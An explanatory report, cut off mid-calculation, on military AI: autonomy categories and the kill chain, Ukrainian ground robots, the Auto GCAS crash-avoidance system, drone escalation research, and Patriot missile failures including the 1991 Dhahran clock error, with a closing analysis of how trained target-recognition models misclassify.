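# Military AI: safer soldiers and the risk of mass-casualty failures from software error, hacking or theft

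## What military AI does, and what a mass-casualty failure is

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise require human perception or judgement, such as picking out a tank in drone video, steering an uncrewed boat or ranking possible targets. As early as the late 1980s, a US program planned the transport of people and supplies, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, an overview from Harvard's Belfer Center (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025). AI became a strategic priority for the US military only around 2017, when the Pentagon set up Project Maven to recognise objects in surveillance footage automatically.

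Armed forces want AI mainly because it keeps their own people away from danger and shortens the time between finding an enemy and striking. But software that steers weapons or recommends targets can kill the wrong people if it fails, an enemy tampers with it or someone steals it.

### Four uses

**Protective automation** shoots down incoming weapons faster than a person could react. The standard example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships have carried since the 1970s. Its radar detects an approaching missile, and its computer tracks the missile and opens fire according to criteria the crew set beforehand.

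**Uncrewed vehicles** carry sensors, cargo or weapons with nobody aboard. The US Navy is introducing uncrewed surface vessels, and Mishra and colleagues note that these can enter contested waters without putting more sailors at risk. Many uncrewed vehicles have a remote human pilot who makes every decision about force.

**Decision-support systems** sort intelligence, propose targets or recommend actions for a person to approve, but they don't fire weapons themselves. One example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven.

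**Autonomous weapons**, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that a Kargu-2 drone had tracked and attacked people in Libya the year before. This may have been the first attack on people by an autonomous weapon, though how far the drone acted without an operator is still disputed.

These uses overlap. A Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon by the definition above, although its purpose is to stop missiles, not to hunt people. The Turkish outlet Anews points out in an explainer that many military drones are not autonomous weapons and that some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

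### Written rules and trained models

A weapon can be automatic without AI because a programmer can write its rules by hand. A hypothetical rule for a ship's gun is to fire if an object approaches faster than 300 metres per second on a course that passes within 500 metres of the ship. Anyone with the code can read and question that rule and, after an accident, find the line that was wrong.

Nobody can write such a rule for recognizing a tank from above when it is half under a tree, so engineers train a model instead. They collect many images in which people have marked the tanks. A program runs each image through a long series of multiplications and additions to produce a score for "tank", compares the score with the human mark, and adjusts the numbers used in the calculation to reduce the error. After millions of repetitions, the program uses those numbers, called the model weights, to give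 mostly correct answers on images like those in the training set, although no line of its code defines a tank.

Engineers must also choose the score above which the system reports a find. A low cut-off catches more tanks, and more tractors.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Smart weapons* that its Avengers Labs platform offers developers 5 million labelled battlefield frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. The ministry says the platform detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in its video streams, taking 2.2 seconds per item. It gives no matching figure for false detections, such as a bus marked as a troop carrier, which matter more for the risk of striking the wrong people.

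A trained model can also fail even if its code has no mistakes. If the training images showed dry summer fields, snow alone may make the results unreliable. Engineers call this difference between training conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift. Ukraine tries to limit it by giving developers data from different weather, times of day and sensors, including thermal cameras.

Maven's original networks did only image recognition. Mishra and colleagues contrast such single-task models with foundation models, the general-purpose models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A foundation model that drafts a strike plan can make many more kinds of error than a single-task network that might mislabel a truck, including some errors that read very plausibly.

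### The kill chain

The kill chain is soldiers' term for the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. It can start, for example, when a reconnaissance drone films a road behind the front.

1. **Detect.** A model marks a moving object in the video.
2. **Identify.** The model labels it an enemy armoured vehicle, with some score attached.
3. **Locate and track.** Software keeps the object's position up to date. If jamming has cut off satellite navigation, the drone can work out its own position by comparing the ground below with stored maps.
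4. **Select.** This vehicle, and not the one behind it, becomes the target.
5. **Strike.** A weapon flies to the target and explodes.
6. **Assess.** Cameras show the result, and somebody, or some program, works out whether a second strike is necessary.

Software can do any of the six steps. A guided weapon is autonomous if software does the fourth, selecting the target, without a human. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a legal analysis published at West Point, treats selection without a human as the core of the definition.

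The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes weapons by the role a person plays in using them. In a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target and the machine may do nearly everything else, including finding and ranking possible targets, timing the shot and homing in. The Ukrainian ministry says its own drones work this way, with an operator making the final choice and the drone then locking on and continuing even if it loses its radio link. In an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, the machine selects the target and fires while a person watches and can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If there is no supervisor, no person is present at the fourth or fifth step. People in the field describe the person in these three arrangements as "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, respectively.

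The difference between a human approving a target and no human selecting one is smaller than it looks. An operator who picks out a particular formation of tanks has selected a target in the department's sense, even if the missile later determines which tank it hits. But releasing a weapon against any tank of a given model does not count as selecting a target, because the department states that a type of target is not a specific target group. In that case, the operator may not know what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

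Diplomats in Geneva made the same distinction in September 2026, in a non-binding text on lethal autonomous weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, the chair of the expert group said that a "specific group of targets" means one determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack. He added that the group's wording depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on the system's purpose. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "is intended" to do. A drone that can choose its own targets, but whose owner means to use it only on targets an operator has chosen, could therefore count as autonomous under the Geneva text and semi-autonomous under the US definition.

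Decision-support systems work earlier in the targeting chain. A person still approves the target, but from a list compiled by software, and errors in that list look like findings to the person approving it.

### Malfunction, hacking and theft

Software error, hacking and theft can each turn a working system into a dangerous one. They differ in who causes the harm and what that party needs to cause it.

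A malfunction can occur without enemy action. The system's own operators use it as intended, but a situation triggers a flaw in the code, the data, a sensor or the screen layout.

In a hack, an attacker makes a system misbehave while its owner is still using it. This may require access to a network, a software update or the training data. Sometimes the attacker can mislead the system's ordinary sensors without breaking in, for example with false satellite signals or a pattern painted on a roof.

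A single theft of a drone, a program or a file of model weights is enough if the thief has the means to use it. A stolen drone requires fuel and explosives, and stolen weights require a sufficiently powerful computer. The owner may be able to repair or switch off its own systems, but this does not affect a stolen copy.

The US Department of Defense uses the term "failure" for both malfunction and hacking. Its open-ended list of causes includes coding errors, faulty human-machine interaction, cyber-attack, supply-chain tampering, jamming, spoofing and decoys, but does not mention theft. A single term makes sense for a commander, because the weapon did not do what it should have done, whatever the cause. For prevention, it is better to separate the causes, because testing in ordinary conditions may expose a coding error but will do little to stop a thief.

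### How many deaths count

Governments have not agreed on how many deaths make an accident a mass-casualty event. The US defense department's nearest term is "unintended engagement", which means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The term applies whether one person dies or a thousand. The department wants to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not to zero, because it reasons that only a weapon that never fires is free of risk.

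In this report, a mass-casualty failure means dozens or more deaths that nobody with authority over the system intended and that can be traced to one fault, intrusion or theft. The deaths can be spread across several explosions. For example, one wrong entry in a target database could send ten missiles to ten wrong houses and kill four people in each, a total of forty deaths.

Whether an attack counts as a failure also depends on what the people with authority over the weapon intended. A thief who flies a stolen drone into a crowd intends the deaths, but he has no authority over the drone, so the attack counts. A strike also counts if the officer responsible believed a false label and thought he was hitting a barracks. If a commander knows that a strike will kill forty civilians and orders it anyway, it is not a failure, whatever software he used. The last two cases can be hard for outsiders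 to tell apart because armies seldom publish what the approving officer knew.

Few accidents with military software kill dozens of people, but smaller ones show how a mass-casualty failure can happen. An air-defence system that mistakes a friendly two-seat jet for a missile and shoots it down kills two people, and the same mistake with an airliner would kill everyone aboard. The smaller accident does not show how likely the larger one is, because airliners keep to known routes and usually stay away from battlefields.

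### Three routes to many deaths

A failure can kill many people most directly through the weapon itself. A missile might hit a full aircraft or a crowded building, or many weapons with the same flaw might attack the wrong targets at once. The death toll depends on the size of the warhead, the number of weapons and how many people are near the point of impact.

A false report from software can cause as many deaths as a malfunctioning weapon. The software might label a school as a headquarters, or show an attack that is not happening, and people who trust the report then fire weapons that work as intended. The number of deaths depends on which weapons those people can launch, and has little to do with how powerful the faulty software is.

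The third route is escalation, in which a mistaken strike or a false alarm draws retaliation, which then draws more. Mishra and colleagues argue that relying too heavily on AI in military decisions makes unintended engagements more likely and leaves diplomats less time to contain a crisis. No known war has begun with an AI error, so this risk remains hypothetical. People take it seriously despite the thin evidence because, unlike the other routes, it has no obvious upper limit on deaths.

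Any of the causes can lead to a mass-casualty failure by any of the routes. For instance, an attacker who hacks a radar system so that it falsely reports an aircraft may start a war.

### Where armed forces use AI now

Ukraine publishes the most detail about its military AI. Its defence ministry said its forces were using more than 70 AI and computer vision systems to strike Russian targets (LB.ua, *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems*, 18 August 2026). More than 200 Ukrainian companies were making drones with AI, and units could order 46 AI products, such as target recognition and automatic terminal guidance, from a state marketplace. The ministry wants computer vision and AI on every drone at the front.

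The August figure does not show growth over the summer, because the ministry had already given "more than 70" on 18 April, as the Kyiv Independent reported in *Ukraine builds AI-driven defense ecosystem as over 200 companies develop drone technologies*. "System" is also a broad term. Ukrinform's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies training AI models using Brave1 Dataroom data* cites a ministry list of battlefield uses that includes drone guidance and the control of autonomous firing positions, but also intelligence analysis and predictions of the enemy's next moves. All these figures come from a government at war that has reason to advertise its arms industry.

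Information on military AI use elsewhere is less complete. A Pentagon official said in court filings that the US military used the Maven Smart System to help strike about 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the 2026 war with Iran. Israel used AI for targeting and defence in the same war and in Lebanon. The Indian Army used 23 AI applications in its 2025 conflict with Pakistan, for tasks that included forecasting the wind for long-range artillery. Mishra and colleagues cite estimates that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028.

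It is unclear how much of this involves autonomous weapons. Reuters, in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, reported growing alarm in September 2026 over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Ukraine's ministry says a human operator makes the final decision on every target. But in June 2026 a senior figure in the country's defence industry claimed that drones with no human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. Nobody has proved that claim, and Anews notes that public information often does not show what part a person played in a given attack.

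## How AI keeps soldiers and pilots out of danger

Ukraine's ground robots protect soldiers by doing dangerous jobs in their place, such as carrying ammunition down roads that enemy drones watch. An American crash-avoidance system called Auto GCAS protects pilots by correcting mistakes that would kill them and by pulling up a jet if its pilot has passed out. Both save lives, although neither relies much on AI.

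### Robots on the supply run

Soldiers at the Ukrainian front need water, food, ammunition and batteries, but large trucks can't reach them. In *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, a study for the defence outlet War on the Rocks, Lesia Bidochko (2026) describes how supplies move from trucks to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally onto soldiers' backs. The wounded have to come back the same way. Russian drones watch the last stretch to the front, which can now be 15 to 20 kilometres long.

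Small wheeled or tracked robots have taken over much of this work. The Ukrainian defence ministry counted 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026, 14,059 in May and 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026*. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) gives the October count as 31,398, about a thousand a day. Nearly all of them were supply runs and evacuations. Bidochko found that combat makes up 2% of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own robot battalion.

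Many robots sent on missions don't come back. *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* (Bidochko, 2026) describes the rescue of a badly wounded Ukrainian soldier who was trapped at his position for 33 days in autumn 2025. His comrades sent seven robots, and mines, drones and gunfire destroyed six of them. The seventh was also damaged but completed a 64-kilometre journey and brought him back alive. If his unit had sent stretcher teams instead, it might have lost several people trying to save one.

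People drive almost all of these robots by remote control. The ministry's monthly figures don't count self-steering robots separately, but Bidochko cites an estimate by the head of Ark Robotics that no more than 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. This is one executive's guess and covers more than ground robots, but if the same share held for October's missions, at most about 300 of them ran without a driver. Bidochko adds that most "autonomous" robots follow a preset path or steer around simple obstacles while a person makes the important decisions.

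Robots protect soldiers mainly by letting them work from a distance. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that the operator survives when the robot is destroyed, although remote control does not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs.

AI could add to that gain by helping more robots reach their destinations. The robots travel at up to 15 kilometres per hour, so a mission can require hours of continuous radio or satellite contact, and losing the video link can leave a robot stuck in a crater. Since mid-2026 Russia has jammed the satellite frequencies that many Ukrainian drones use. Ukrainian developers are therefore working on software that navigates without GPS, recognises hazards and brings a robot home after it loses contact. They also want one operator to supervise several machines, because today each machine usually needs its own operator.

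An army that runs out of robots has to send people again. Ukrainian forces say they hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and so forced Russia to go back to using troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The number is doubtful, because the Ukrainian General Staff counted only 3,213 for the whole period since 2022.

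### A jet that pulls itself up

A fighter pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness because the force drains blood from the brain. *Point of Recovery*, an article by Shapiro in the US Air Force's Airman Magazine, describes a student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 G, or eight times normal gravity. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds while his instructor shouted "recover" over the radio. The jet rolled upright and climbed less than four seconds before it would have crashed.

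The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, had taken the controls. It works in five steps:

1. The computer uses the jet's GPS position and altitude to predict its path.
2. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain stored on board.
3. If the path runs into the ground, it prompts the pilot to pull away.
4. If the pilot does nothing, an autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 G.
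5. Once the jet is on a safe course, the pilot gets control back.

None of these steps requires a trained model. Engineers know the shape of the ground and how an F-16 climbs, so they can write the rules by hand, as they did for the Phalanx gun. The rules depend on an accurate map and an accurate position for the aircraft. With a false position, the computer would check the path against the wrong terrain.

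The designers ranked three requirements. First, the system must do no harm, for example by never exceeding the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. Second, it must not interfere with normal flying, including low-level attacks and close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions. The computer waits until the last moment to meet the second requirement, since pilots who train close to the ground would soon tire of a system that pulled up early. Lockheed Martin, one of the developers, adds on its *Auto GCAS* page that the pilot can override the system.

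Shapiro reports that in testing that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. That record covers only the situations the testers flew. After the system entered service, a test squadron was still checking fixes for problems found in the field, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the collision-avoidance system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so one may simply be more recent. Both pilot counts exceed the ten lives the Air Force had expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life.

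These figures for lives saved are unusually reliable because it is fairly clear what would have happened otherwise. An unconscious pilot in a steep dive a few seconds from the ground will almost certainly die. Even so, the student's instructor learned only after landing, from the cockpit display recording, whether the computer or the student had pulled the jet up.

The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, which cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The 98% figure is harder to check because neither organisation gives the number of equipped jets that still crashed this way alongside its list of saves.

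### The exposure sum

Auto GCAS worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the program because of accident data that turned out to be incomplete. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a colonel who was both a pilot and a physician, reviewed the data and found that the study "did not have denominators," meaning it lacked the number of hours flown. Shapiro reports that after adding the hours, Mapes saw that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

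Ukraine's robots need the same kind of data. The simplest estimate of the lives they save is:

deaths avoided = human trips avoided × chance of death per trip

If each of the robots' 31,398 missions in October replaced one trip by one soldier, and each trip had a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, the robots would have saved about 31 lives that month, or about 314 if the chance was 1 in 100. Both risk figures are invented, and the estimate is proportional to them.

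The number of trips avoided is uncertain too. Robots carry small loads, so replacing one pickup run might take four robot missions. October's missions would then have replaced about 7,850 runs. If each pickup carried two people, and each person faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of being killed on a run, the estimate falls to about 16 lives saved. Units also earn points for robot missions and can spend them on equipment, which gives them a reason to make many short trips and log every one.

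Neither the ministry's monthly counts nor Bidochko's study gives a death rate for crewed supply runs, and robot losses are a poor substitute. CEPA, an American think tank, describes roads to the city of Kostyantynivka littered with destroyed robots, and one brigade reported losing two to five a day. But robots are slower than pickups, so a driver might have faced less danger on the same trip, and commanders send robots down roads where they would not send a driver.

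When a robot makes a trip that no soldier would have made, it saves no driver, but it may save a wounded soldier or troops who would have run out of water. Counting only the drivers kept out of danger misses this benefit. Ukraine's Artan special operations unit said its robots rescued 45 troops and moved more than 41 tonnes of supplies in the summer of 2026, London Loves Business reported. The unit didn't disclose how many robots it used or how many journeys they made, and it isn't possible to say how many of the 45 would have died without them.

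The sum also leaves out the crews who are still exposed because they launch and repair the robots near the front. A full calculation would subtract their deaths.

In 2024, the Ukrainian General Staff used a model to estimate that systematic use of ground robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30%. That figure is the upper limit of a forecast made before most of the robots' missions. Ukraine could now test it, because the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026. It could compare each unit's losses before and after its robots arrived, and with losses in units still waiting for theirs. The comparison would have to allow for the likelihood that units in the most dangerous sectors got robots first. It would also require casualty records that a country at war has good reason to keep secret.

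Without those records, we have only expert judgement, much of it favourable. Robert Tollast, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, said the robots are "regularly saving the lives of soldiers" in evacuation, resupply and mine clearance (RUSI, *‘Robots don’t bleed’*). He is probably right, but the number of lives saved is unknown.

### Is cheaper force used more often?

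The exposure calculation treats the number of missions as fixed. But a commander who risks no soldiers may order attacks he would otherwise refuse, and a government may enter fights it would have avoided. AI then still saves lives on each mission, but the total number of people killed on all sides goes up.

Ukraine sent 28 armed robots and no soldiers against Russian lines in one assault, as Axe (2026) reported in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Russian drones defeated them. Axe thought the defeat would hardly matter, because Ukrainian factories are making tens of thousands of ground robots and a later attempt could succeed. Few commanders could accept the loss of 28 crews so easily. Still, Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so the assault isn't evidence that robots make a country more willing to go to war.

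Research on drones addresses that question more directly. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and an Air Force reserve officer, reviews it in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Earlier studies found that US presidents, national security officials and the American public were more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg accepts this finding and asks what happens when the other side shoots the drone down.

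To find out, he ran wargames in 2017 with 28 people who had military experience. He randomly assigned them to seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to the same incident, in which Katunia, a fictional state, had shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. He told four teams that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. He told the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

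None of the drone teams recommended military strikes on Katunia. They chose diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed. All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes, and two also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If exactly three of the teams would have struck regardless of the type of aircraft, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg considers the sample too small for statistical inference, so he also surveyed 158 US military officers. They too preferred a milder response to the loss of a drone, even compared with the loss of a crewed aircraft whose pilot had been rescued. Whether an aircraft has a crew therefore seems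 to affect the response even when nobody dies.

Two incidents in 2015 fit the pattern of countries retaliating less when they lose a drone than when they lose a crewed aircraft. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

This is good evidence that losing a machine provokes less retaliation than losing a crew, but it is a much weaker reply to the objection about frequency. The drone in the wargame was unarmed and killed nobody, so the game can't show how a country responds when an uncrewed weapon kills its people. The players were all on the American side. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot down drones, which would make incidents more common.

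In *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an MIT News interview about his later book, Lin-Greenberg says that drones widen the range of situations in which leaders will use force. He warns of "moral hazard", meaning that leaders take more risks because they bear less of the consequences, and he doesn't claim that drones prevent war. Whether drones lead to fewer wars or more therefore depends on how much they increase the number of clashes and how much they reduce the chance that any one clash becomes a war. For example, if drones triple the number of clashes but cut that chance to a quarter of its previous level, wars fall by 25%. If they only halve the chance, wars rise by 50%. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to choose between these cases, and Lin-Greenberg regards the effect of more autonomous drones as an open question.

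### Does the risk move to civilians?

A related objection is that removing soldiers from the battlefield shifts the danger to the civilians who remain there. A distant attacker may see less of what he is shooting at, and an enemy who can't reach the attacker's soldiers may hit easier targets instead.

The objection doesn't apply to everything in this section. A robot that carries water to a trench moves no risk onto civilians, and Auto GCAS lowers the risk to civilians by preventing crashes that could hit people on the ground. The U.S. Air Force lists people on the ground among those the system protects in a photo caption in *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

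The worry is more serious with armed systems. Ukraine has no strategic bombers to match Russia's and relies heavily on long-range drones to hit refineries, ports and power substations in Russia and occupied Ukraine. Its drone forces claimed to have struck 205 Russian tankers in July 2026, a figure that Bidochko says nobody can independently verify. She writes that the campaign treats ordinary cargo traffic as a military weakness. No Ukrainian pilot is at risk, but ships' crews and households that lose power bear some of the danger and hardship. Russia sends too many attack drones for Ukraine to stop with Western missiles alone. In both campaigns, cheap uncrewed weapons have extended the war to more places, though neither is evidence that crewed aircraft would have harmed fewer civilians per strike.

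Supporters of uncrewed weapons argue that these weapons can harm fewer people. A soldier who sees a figure in a doorway may have a second to decide whether to shoot, and may die if he waits. A drone operator can watch the same doorway for an hour and risk only a machine. Better cameras and software that recognises weapons or vehicles could help him decide. Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that drones can also reduce harm indirectly. Teams that had lost only a drone launched no strikes, and one player argued against striking partly because it might kill Katunians.

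The argument about sensing depends on the operator having a good view and time to use it, and in Ukraine he often has neither. Bidochko notes that the satellite link frequently can't carry continuous video from an armed ground robot, even without jamming. UNITED24 Media, drawing on the manufacturer's account, describes a mission in which a drone damaged the aiming module of a robot with a heavy machine gun, and the robot carried on towards a group of Russian troops. The manufacturer presents this as proof of toughness, but in a village where people still live, that damage would be a reason to stop.

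A commander can use the time saved by better sensors to strike more targets instead of checking each one more carefully. A weapon that halves civilian deaths per strike but triples the number of strikes kills 50% more civilians. To find out whether uncrewed weapons reduce civilian deaths overall, researchers would need to compare civilian deaths per strike for crewed and uncrewed weapons against similar targets in similar places, then multiply each figure by the number of strikes that kind of weapon makes possible.

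## How software errors in weapons kill

Weapon software can kill by failing to stop a real attack or by directing fire at people who aren't attacking. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has failed in both ways. In 1991 a Patriot battery did not fire at an Iraqi missile, which then killed 28 soldiers, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two allied aircraft. Programmers had written the Patriot's rules by hand, so investigators could trace much of what went wrong.

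### A tenth of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base never fired. Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explained why in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

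Engineers had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 2,400 kilometres per hour. They expected a battery to run for a few hours and then move. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in one place for days and faced Scuds flying at about 6,000 kilometres per hour.

Once the radar has detected a possible Scud, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time since the last detection to work out where the missile should appear next. It then processes only the radar signals from that area, called the range gate.

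The Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To get seconds, the software multiplied the count by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers held only 24 binary digits. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* shows that cutting off the remaining digits left 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million.

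The error over 100 hours follows from that:

1. Each tick of the clock lost 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ seconds, or about 0.000000095 seconds.
2. In 100 hours the clock ticked 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times.
3. The total error was therefore about 0.343 seconds.
4. A missile travelling at 2,000 metres per second covers about 687 metres in that time.

GAO calculated the error for several running times:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
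|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a faster missile than the one GAO describes in its text. At the speed in the text, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. Either shift would have made the Patriot lose its target, which happened once the range gate had shifted by 50%. Israeli data showed a 20% shift after 8 hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50% after about 20 hours, and the Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100.

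Skeel noticed that this rounding error doesn't fully explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both times were wrong by almost the same amount, subtracting one from the other should have removed nearly all the error. He found that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion while adapting the Patriot to fast missiles, but had put it in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The software therefore subtracted a shortened time from an accurate one, which left the full error of a third of a second.

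The Army knew about the shift two weeks before the attack. The office in charge of the Patriot received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. It assumed that other users didn't run their batteries for eight hours at a time, and it never worked out when tracking would fail. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how long was too long. Restarting the system would have reset the clock and taken 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

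Even with a correct clock, the Patriot might not have saved the soldiers. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) concluded that two key documents didn't support the project manager's claim that the Patriot had succeeded against 70% of Iraqi Scuds. Later analyses suggested that it may have missed every Scud it targeted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Dhahran had enough deaths to count as a mass-casualty failure, and the software fault is certain, but nobody knows how many of the 28 would have lived without it.

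### Two allied aircraft in 2003

The Patriot did much better against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

But Patriots also killed three allied airmen. On 23 March a US battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot crews had no orders to defend against aircraft in that war, but they could protect themselves against such missiles. The battery's crew had about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

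The Patriot checks for friendly aircraft by exchanging coded radio signals with them, a method called "identification friend or foe" (IFF), according to MIT Technology Review. A reply can confirm a friend, but silence doesn't prove that an object is hostile, because a missile and a friendly jet with broken equipment both fail to reply. British investigators suspected that the Tornado's IFF equipment had lost power although it appeared to the crew to be working normally, FlightGlobal (2004) reported. They also blamed the Patriot's classification criteria, rules for opening fire and crew training. The battery was in "autonomous mode", which here seems to mean that it lacked its normal communications, not that it chose targets without its crew.

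In April a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 after classifying it as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* lists the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, among the dead.

The Defense Science Board found that the Mode IV IFF system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and couldn't understand why nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries also shared too little information with other air-defence systems. The Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to examine each object. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while only nine enemy missiles threatened defended areas.

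The Patriot's friendly-fire record looks excellent or poor depending on whether it is measured against missions flown or targets fired at. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 missions, or about 0.005%. But according to the board's summary, they fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their targets were friendly.

The board recommended giving operators more control and fixing the IFF system. But operators who take longer to check a suspected missile also take longer to fire at a real one, so making the system more cautious reduces false alarms but makes missed attacks more likely. A missed attack killed 28 people at Dhahran, and the false alarms of 2003 killed three. Better information, such as that from working IFF equipment, can reduce both kinds of error.

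The board cautioned that both shootdowns involved a complex chain of failures and that it often lacked the data to establish exact causes. Its full report remains classified.

### How trained models go wrong

In both wars, the Patriot operated in conditions its designers had not planned for. Engineers could correct the clock within five days because they could find the faulty calculation. Developers of a trained model have no such calculation to correct, so they usually have to collect new examples, retrain the model and check that it hasn't become worse at something else. Less is publicly known about trained models in weapons than about the Patriot, so the examples below are invented.

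A model can score well in testing and still fail under **distribution shift**, when the images it sees in use differ from those it was trained on. Developers normally test a model on images set aside from the same collection they use for training. Suppose 95% of the test images show summer and 5% show snow, and a model is right on 96% of the summer images but only half of the snow images. Its overall score is 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 50% = 93.7%. In January, when every image shows snow, it will be right only half the time.

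The enemy can also cause a shift by changing how its equipment looks. If crews weld metal cages onto their tanks to stop drones, the tanks no longer look like those in older training images, and the model may miss them. If developers respond by lowering the score required for a detection, the model might then mistake farm machinery with a metal frame for a tank.

A model may also rely on irrelevant features. Suppose soldiers photographed most enemy trucks on muddy tracks and most civilian trucks on paved roads. The model can score well by recognising mud, because training rewards any pattern that predicts the right label. It will also pass a test on images from the same collection. The error appears only when a farmer drives down a muddy track and the model labels the truck as enemy. Engineers can find the error in advance by placing the same truck on different backgrounds and checking whether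 the score changes, but only if they think to test the background.

Another problem is **confident error**. Many image classifiers give each possible label a raw score, then convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Each percentage is the exponential of that label's score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all labels. If a model knows only "tank", "truck" and "bus", and scores them 6, 2 and 1, the result is about 98% for "tank". A combine harvester could produce those scores even though none of the labels is correct. The 98% measures only how "tank" scored relative to the other two labels, not whether the object is any of the three.

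Developers can check whether objects given a 98% score for being tanks are tanks 98% of the time, and adjust the scores if they aren't. But the check holds only for conditions like those in the test. In different conditions, an officer may see the same high score beside a much less reliable label.

### More false alarms than enemies

Even a model that performs as well in the field as in testing can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are hostile. Its classifier correctly flags 95 of the hostile vehicles (95%) and wrongly flags 198 of the others (2%).

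- Correct alarms: 95% of 100 = 95.
- False alarms: 2% of 9,900 = 198.
- Share of alarms that are correct: 95 ÷ (95 + 198) = 32%.

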